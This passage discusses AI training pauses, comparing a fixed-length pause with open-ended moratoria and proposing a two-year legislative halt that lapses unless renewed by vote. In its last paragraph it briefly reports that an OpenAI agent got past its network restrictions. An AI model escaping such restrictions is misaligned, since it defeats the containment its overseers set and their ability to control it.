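India's moratorium on Bt brinjal gives some support to the fear that a temporary pause will become permanent. Like the moratorium, the 2025 statement has no end date and includes a condition that depends on public opinion. The 2023 letter avoided this risk by asking for a pause of months, but a fixed-length pause can end before anyone has made AI safer.

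A legislature could combine the two approaches by halting some kinds of training for two years and requiring a new vote to extend the halt. MacAskill and Assadi recommend something similar for major treaties. When the halt came up for renewal, its supporters would have to show what researchers had done with the time, and its opponents would have to explain why it was now safe to resume training. But if the vote failed for political reasons, training would resume regardless of the evidence.

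Companies have tended to end their pauses early. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and less than a month later another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions. As competition grew, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. A company that can end its own pause is unlikely to make it permanent, but may resume before fixing the problem.
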